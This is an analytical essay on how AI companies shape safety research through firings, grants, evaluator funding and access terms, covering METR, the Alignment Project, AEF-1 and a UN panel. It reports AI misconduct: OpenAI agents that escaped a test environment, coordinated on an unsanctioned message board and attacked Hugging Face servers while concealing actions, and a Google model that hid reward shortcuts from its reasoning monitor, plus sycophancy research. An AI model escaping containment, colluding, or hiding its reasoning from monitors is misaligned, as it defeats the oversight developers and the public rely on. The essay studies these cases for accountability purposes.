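Timnit Gebru led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell until December 2020. Gebru and several colleagues had submitted a conference paper on racial bias in large language models, which Google was already using in search, and the company asked her to withdraw it. Both sides agree that she left after this request, but Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned it, while Google says she offered to resign and it accepted. In an email quoted by Fortune (2020), Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff that the paper did not meet the company's standard for publication because it overlooked too much existing work.

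Companies can also reorganise a team without firing anyone. In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team and moved the staff to other teams (Fortune, 2024). Its leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving the company, partly because so many people reviewed OpenAI's publications that it had become hard to write about every topic he considered important. In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

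The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Reorganisations are weak evidence of capture in any case, because safety staff who work alongside the people training a model may influence it more than a separate team would, though they may also find it harder to object.

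A more serious dispute followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. In early October OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

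OpenAI said that Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers it fired, had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the information was. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. ABC News reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, the three deny that they were the source of a press leak and say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

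Outsiders can't tell who is right. Any company may fire people who mishandle secrets, and METR had already published a detailed account of the incident in August, so the dismissals did not keep its findings from the public. Whoever is right, the letter's point about fear still applies if the rule was unclear, because careful employees will share less with outside investigators than OpenAI itself might want. If the three broke a clear rule, their colleagues can simply follow it.

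### What companies publish about safety

Dramatic cases like these can't show what company research looks like overall. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington).

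The researchers first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", which removed about half of the papers. They then used an OpenAI language model to select the remaining papers that were really about safety and reliability. That left 1,178 papers, which the model sorted into eight categories. The paper is inconsistent about which OpenAI model they used and doesn't mention checking the labels by hand, so small differences between categories deserve little weight.

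Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluating models, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias came overwhelmingly from universities. The companies' choices of topic also had more influence, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. Strauss and colleagues conclude that business incentives increasingly shape what companies study.

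Yet companies devoted at least as large a share of their published research to safety as universities did. The paper's data table lists 383 safety papers and 2,157 "all generative AI" papers for companies, and 795 and 6,104 for universities. Despite their label, the "all generative AI" counts must exclude safety papers, because the four numbers add up to exactly the total of 9,439 papers. Safety therefore made up 15% of company papers (383 of 2,540) and 12% of university papers (795 of 6,899). Strauss and colleagues give similar shares, 16% and 12%, after dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

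By their count, only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers on generative AI dealt with high-stakes problems of systems in use, such as misinformation or medical applications. The breakdown below uses their counts, again with credit divided among institutions. The percentages are shares of each group's papers on generative AI.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
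| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Influence on users' behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

These numbers are rough because they come from keyword searches. Companies lag mainly on medicine and misinformation. They publish proportionally twice as much as universities on accuracy, which includes coding errors and false statements (hallucinations). Commercial motives could explain this, since customers dislike wrong answers, but the research also addresses a problem that users have now.

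Profit can't fully explain the gaps, because universities have no chatbots to sell and yet barely study some of the same subjects. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, found the same neglect at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, ten concerned users' thinking or mental health. Two papers dealt with addiction to AI systems, and none with deskilling, the loss of abilities through reliance on AI. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five causes. One is "academic research capture", in which academics follow companies that have more money, computing power and talent. Another is that harms to thinking and mental health are hard to identify early. They acknowledge that the list rests heavily on their own perceptions, and their data can't separate the causes.

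Another possible reason is that academics lack the data. Companies can see how people use their systems, which failures users report, and how behaviour changes over time. Outside researchers mostly work from press reports of incidents and a few old or heavily aggregated collections of conversations. Strauss and colleagues propose that verified academics receive limited samples of usage records, that accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and that regulators can demand the rest. They would also give companies some legal protection for sharing these records, which can expose them to lawsuits. The proposal is sensible, but it would mainly help people who study released products. Studying how a dangerous behaviour arose in training requires different records.

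### Present harms and future risks

Some AI ethics scholars object that the companies' idea of safety favours technical problems and speculative disasters over harms that people already suffer. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commerce and partly to "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with existential risks such as human extinction. On this view, researchers who treat the model itself as the source of danger pay less attention to how companies sell and use it. If so, "safety" could become a form of co-option that leaves the companies' most profitable practices unchallenged.

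The dispute is also between two academic communities, AI safety and AI ethics. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces AI safety's early focus on alignment to Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing about existential risk. AI ethics drew on older studies of technology and society, and gained momentum as deployed systems caused documented harms. Critics say that AI safety's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, made the field ideologically uniform and excluded outsiders. Bo and colleagues count Lazar and Nelson (2023) among the scholars who have tried to close the gap between the two communities.

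The evidence for neglect of present harms is mixed. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the documentation of seven leading model families and found that discrimination and hate speech had been a main concern throughout. Those subjects and false information were also the leading safety topics at the AI conferences. These findings are compatible with those of Strauss and colleagues, because a company can test its product for bias and mention the results without publishing research on the subject. But they make the charge of neglect more convincing for addiction and deskilling than for discrimination.

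A survey by Bo and colleagues suggests that researchers' training explains some of the preference for technical work that critics attribute to corporate interest. The survey covered 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 71% of them in academia, and recruited largely from one conference. Those in technical fields tended to put less value on studies with human participants and to collaborate less across disciplines.

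Defenders of work on future risks reply that if AI could cause a catastrophe, preventing one is worthwhile no matter who pays for the research or whether a company finds it convenient. These risks have also become harder to call speculative since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from their testing environment. Alignment researchers had long worried about systems that act against their developers' intentions.

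This is a good answer to the claim that such research is pointless, but it doesn't settle how much effort the research should get. Alignment also makes products more useful, and Strauss and colleagues note that it helped bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to prominence. A company would pay for some alignment work even if its managers cared nothing about catastrophe. A harder test is whether companies support safety research that would lose them customers if it succeeded. Chalkidis and Søgaard want AI assistants to encourage users who rely on them too much to disengage, but see no economic reason for a company to build that.

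### What only insiders can study

The best argument for doing safety research inside companies is that insiders can study models nobody else can. They can examine a system before its release, watch it change during training and run experiments on its internal records. Companies also publish some findings that embarrass them. Strauss and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. One of the papers found that people's ratings, which developers including Anthropic routinely use to train models, sometimes favour a well-written, agreeable answer over a correct one.

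Google published a more striking example in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Google reported that during one training run it had accidentally applied to this reasoning a penalty for taking shortcuts. The penalty made the reasoning a worse guide to what the model was doing. By Google's figures, the model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

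Someone who could only query the finished model would have been unlikely to discover this. The result is useful to any developer tempted to penalize a model for what it writes in its reasoning, and Google had to admit a mistake to report it. This is evidence against the view that company safety research is only public relations.

It is weaker evidence about selective publication, because Google decided what to release. The finding also supported Google's existing policy of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Publishing would be harder if a result showed, just before a model's release, that the model was unsafe to sell. Outsiders can't know how often companies get such results, or how often they publish them.

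### When AI does the research

Research staff act as a check on a company because they can object, resign or talk to reporters. That check may weaken as AI takes over more of the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It covers research and development in general, so the share for safety research may differ.

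Whittaker's argument about compute extends easily to safety research done with AI, although her 2021 essay doesn't discuss this. Suppose that strong models make safety researchers much more productive, and that companies can use their best models before anyone else and run more copies than a university could afford. Company researchers would then pull ahead even if academics were just as talented. Academics would need the companies' models both as research tools and as objects of study, and a developer could limit their access or charge more than they could pay. Outsiders might also struggle to check results that a company's AI produced faster than people could read them.

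The premise about early access matters most. If companies sell their strongest models soon after completing them, at prices universities can afford, automation could narrow the gap between universities and companies. A small group could run experiments that once required a large staff, and professors would have less reason to join a company for its large team. Open-weight models would give academics more secure access, because a developer can't withdraw copies they have already downloaded. If companies instead keep their best models for internal use, the gap grows with every improvement to those models.

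Access to a strong model would help less with missing evidence. A university could use the best model in the world to design experiments, write code and analyse public data, but it could not have found Google's training mistake without the records of the training run.

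## Company money in outside alignment research and evaluation

An AI company can influence outside researchers by paying them, lending them its models or hiring them later, even though it can't fire a university professor or close a non-profit. Their independence therefore depends on who provides the money, who chooses the recipients, who controls access and publication, and where staff come from and go next. Researchers can be independent in some of these respects but not others. A professor with an unconditional grant from OpenAI takes company money but can publish anything. An evaluator, meaning an outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, may refuse company money but still need a company's permission to publish its findings.

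### Grants from companies

In the simplest arrangement, the company awards the grants itself. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million of Superalignment Fast Grants, in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Academic labs, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. OpenAI also listed the topics it wanted studied, including one its own staff were working on, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

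A grant like this gives the funder more influence over which questions researchers study than over what they conclude. Many academics would have chosen the same topics, and few could have paid for the research themselves. But a student who spends a year on a topic from OpenAI's list can't use that year to study other questions, such as whether OpenAI's products mislead their users.

Anthropic's Fellows Program ties researchers to the company more closely. Anthropic pays the fellows, its employees mentor them, and it may hire those who do well. This is a good way to train alignment researchers, but it would be odd to call their research outside research.

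Companies can also pool their money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Later that year, it announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists. The fund's advisory committee was to include outside experts, experienced grant-makers and experts from AI companies. Pooling makes it harder for one company to reward researchers who are friendly to it. It does less to prevent bias toward interests the companies share, such as avoiding costly regulation, and the companies still have some influence over who gets funded.

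It is unclear how much the forum's staff can resist its members. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* asked how many full-time employees it had, whom they answered to and what its budget was, and pointed out that some industry bodies have real power while others are mostly publicity. The answers matter more if the forum takes on a larger role. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that, because philanthropy is too unpredictable, companies pay for outside testing through a common fund that the forum would help start. No company would then pay its own inspector directly, but if contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked the inspections could stop paying.

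### The Alignment Project

Abdalla and Abdalla suggested a stricter separation, in which industry money might go only to national funding bodies. The closest equivalent in alignment research is the £27 million Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, launched in July 2025. Its backers include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies and several philanthropies, but also Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. AISI did not break down the rest by donor in its announcement, so industry's full share could be considerably larger.

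UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Shortlisted applicants revised their plans with AISI's help, expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding.

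OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant does not influence the selection process and only lets the project fund more proposals that experts have already vetted. This is believable for the first round, since it would have been late to change the criteria, but it is one funder's account of its own conduct. AISI's announcement does not name the reviewers or the board, or explain whether backers can see proposals or object to them. Publishing the reviewers' interests and a rule against donor involvement would take little effort and resolve most of the uncertainty about funders' influence.

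The Alignment Project follows the Abdallas' suggestion more closely in selecting applications than in setting the agenda. Companies that pay into it know their money will fund alignment research, whereas a general research council might spend it on alignment, labour economics or a history of the companies' lobbying. Alignment research also makes AI products more useful, so the topic suits the donors even if they never see an application.

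Within that topic, though, the grants do not seem to have been chosen to serve AI companies' commercial plans. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is using its grant to develop a system whose checking component has as little agency as possible, while the companies are competing to sell agents. Other projects apply the economics of incentives to AI, or try to make the outcome of training more predictable. OpenAI argues that outside groups should explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans, in case today's methods stop working. The three projects that AISI chose to describe are consistent with that aim, though an institute would naturally describe its most attractive ones.

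Unlike an ordinary funding council, AISI also tests AI companies' models, so it raises money for its grant programme from companies that it assesses. The money goes to researchers outside AISI, and nothing suggests that the funding has made any of AISI's tests more lenient. Still, a national body that took industry money under the Abdallas' suggestion would ideally not also test its funders' models.

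### Evaluators and their donors

METR, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's runaway agents, says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also can't take donations from employees of the leading ones, or donations made at their direction. The companies do give it large amounts of free access to their models, which it uses for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Its money comes from foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled charitable funds, with a small contract from the European AI Office and support from AISI.

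Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the studies of industry ties in social media research, thinks such arrangements only move the conflict of interest one step back. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) maps the connections of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR. He claims that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, a forum member.

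Some of METR's supporters have ties to investors in Anthropic. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences for their support. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, took part in it. METR's published rule on donations covers companies and their employees but does not mention investors, who may have more to gain from a company's success than most of its staff. Other METR donors, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, are large general-purpose charities.

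Bak-Coleman's test comes from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, in which METR asks staff to write down their potential conflicts in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR wrote this about the people working on a particular assessment, and Bak-Coleman extends it to the whole network of donors and former employers. Most people, the argument goes, would have less trust in environmental inspectors of BP and Shell if a charity backed by oil investors paid for the inspectors.

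That seems right, and it is a fair standard for an organisation whose value depends on being believed. But the test measures credibility, and people can distrust accurate work. The map also doesn't weight the ties by kind or strength, so a person who left OpenAI on bad terms counts much like one who hopes to return. Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and former employees have sold theirs, and replies that the problem is structural. That may be enough to explain how the work is perceived, but an estimate of actual bias depends heavily on whether a donor still profits.

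Even the direction of the bias is uncertain. A donor with shares in Anthropic would gain from a gentle report on Anthropic but might also gain from a harsh one on OpenAI. Criticism of a company its donors have invested in is therefore stronger evidence of an evaluator's independence than criticism of a competitor.

### The evaluators' rules

Evaluators have also written their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, which the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, followed in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for "embedded" evaluators who would work inside the companies with access like that of employees. The letter asks that AI companies not own or govern these evaluators, have other significant business with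 them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also asks for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. More than a hundred people signed it, including Joy Buolamwini, whose work on bias in face recognition belongs to the AI ethics tradition.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds that the AEF-1 checklist covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor, so it misses anyone who has just left or is about to join. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks about the previous 48 months. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the checklist answer was "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with the company.

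However, Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report. The checklist missed the conflict, but METR disclosed it anyway. Disclosure is better than secrecy, but it did not remove the evaluator's reason to please a possible employer.

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI after complaining that its research team was turning into an advocacy arm. He then joined METR and worked on a report that assessed OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention his earlier job, and readers should have been told about it. But any bias could as easily run against OpenAI as in its favor, and an evaluator that refused to hire former employees would lose the people who know best where to look.

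AEF-1 also bars the assessed company from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose this. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations have a stricter custom for such cases, letting an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss a guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations.

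### Who controls access and publication

Company money may be a smaller problem than the conditions outside evaluators work under. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that these evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that even the best outside assessments lack features that are standard in other industries, such as auditors' extensive use of non-public information.

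METR has been open about this. In the forum post *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and its report on the Hugging Face break-in (METR, 2026) show that its terms have since improved.

| Work | Access | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Too little for a proper evaluation | Confidentiality agreements gave METR no right to disclose its findings |
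| Risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | The most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and non-public information | No approval of the final report, but each company could remove its own non-public information or withdraw silently |
| Investigation of OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | Visits to OpenAI and records of the agents' behaviour | OpenAI could remove non-public information and suggest other edits |

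METR admits in the risk report that its need for good relations with companies affected the work. It set a high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Any careful author drops weak claims, but it would be worrying if METR held flattering claims to a lower standard. METR stands by its conclusions.

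The August investigation shows that an evaluator in this position can still publish damaging findings. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, released a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account. The investigators found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

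But OpenAI had already disclosed the incident and chose what the investigators could study. Commenters on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that the work covered only 7 to 13 July and a fixed list of seven questions. METR could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. The investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to read the records because they were short of time, and in one case the model's summary played down an agent's deception. However, OpenAI twice invited the team back when its data proved inadequate, and provided computing worth about $400,000 at the usual prices.

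METR disclosed that it had also changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after feedback from OpenAI, and it stated whether important redactions remained. Readers therefore have more reason to trust that the reported events happened than that they were the worst ones in the records.

OpenAI has since signed agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI grants this access voluntarily, so an evaluator can do little about the shortfall.

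### The UN's panel

The same questions apply to bodies that review evidence without testing models themselves. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, and Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) lists employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft among them. The panel's preliminary report named Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its funders. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained that the report gave no funding amounts or conditions and no declarations of members' interests. They added that this was not evidence of capture.

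In September 2026 the journalist Nafeez Ahmed reported, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026), that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the report, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, which is more than most organisations concede. The acknowledgement supports the case for publishing each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does, but it does not establish that the conflicts changed the panel's conclusions.

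The panel had published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident, four days earlier. The accompanying UN press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is critical of OpenAI. It concludes that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem and neglects legal liability. Their objection resembles the concern about industrial distraction, in which sound work on one cause draws attention away from another. But the brief covers both causes, and many alignment researchers without a company grant would also have started with the agents' goals, so its framing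 can't show whether the donors had any effect.

### Shared beliefs

The people in these networks also share ideas. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, *First Monday*, 2024) describes how a community influenced by effective altruism built AI safety into a field. Career advisers encouraged talented people to work on AI risk, and members discussed it on web forums. Forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive made the problem look urgent, and prize competitions rewarded work on it. Members then moved into companies, universities and policy organisations, and took their assumptions with them.

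Philanthropic funding can narrow a field much as company funding does. A foundation that supports people who already worry about extinction will get more research on extinction, even if every grantee is honest. The mechanism is the same as in industrial selection, except that the funder chooses grantees based on its convictions rather than its profits.

Capture by a set of beliefs becomes capture by industry only if the results serve the industry, which they sometimes do. The AI safety community has supplied AI companies with skilled staff, and the belief that AI will soon be immensely powerful helps those companies raise money. The Logic's *Doom Inc* notes that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety groups, also gave $30 million to OpenAI. Yet the core ideas came from writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky before today's AI companies had much money to offer, and people who hold them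 have called for halting the development of more powerful models, which would badly hurt the companies' business. Parts of the field may be captured by a set of beliefs, but critics who call this industry capture need to show that people in the field abandon those beliefs when they conflict with a company's interests.

### The critics' funders

Critics of the industry also have donors and careers to consider. Tech Policy Press, which published the complaints about the UN panel's funding, has received money from the Omidyar Network and disclosed this beneath the July article. Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) started with money from the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. A foundation that wants to hear about the harms of technology can select researchers who already emphasise them. A scholar known for criticising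 Google would also find it awkward to report that a Google product had turned out well.

Selection and career incentives can also bias critics, who should disclose their funding by the same rules. Critics' and evaluators' donors have less similar interests. If DAIR published a favorable study of a chatbot, the Ford Foundation might be disappointed, but it would not lose an investment. A donor who funds an evaluator and owns part of an AI company could lose a great deal if the evaluator published a bad report on that company. General-purpose foundations may hold technology shares in their endowments, so the difference would be one of degree, though probably a large one.

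The larger difference is in access. DAIR can study workers, datasets and public products without a company's permission. METR can seek money from many donors, but only OpenAI could let it read the records of OpenAI's agents.
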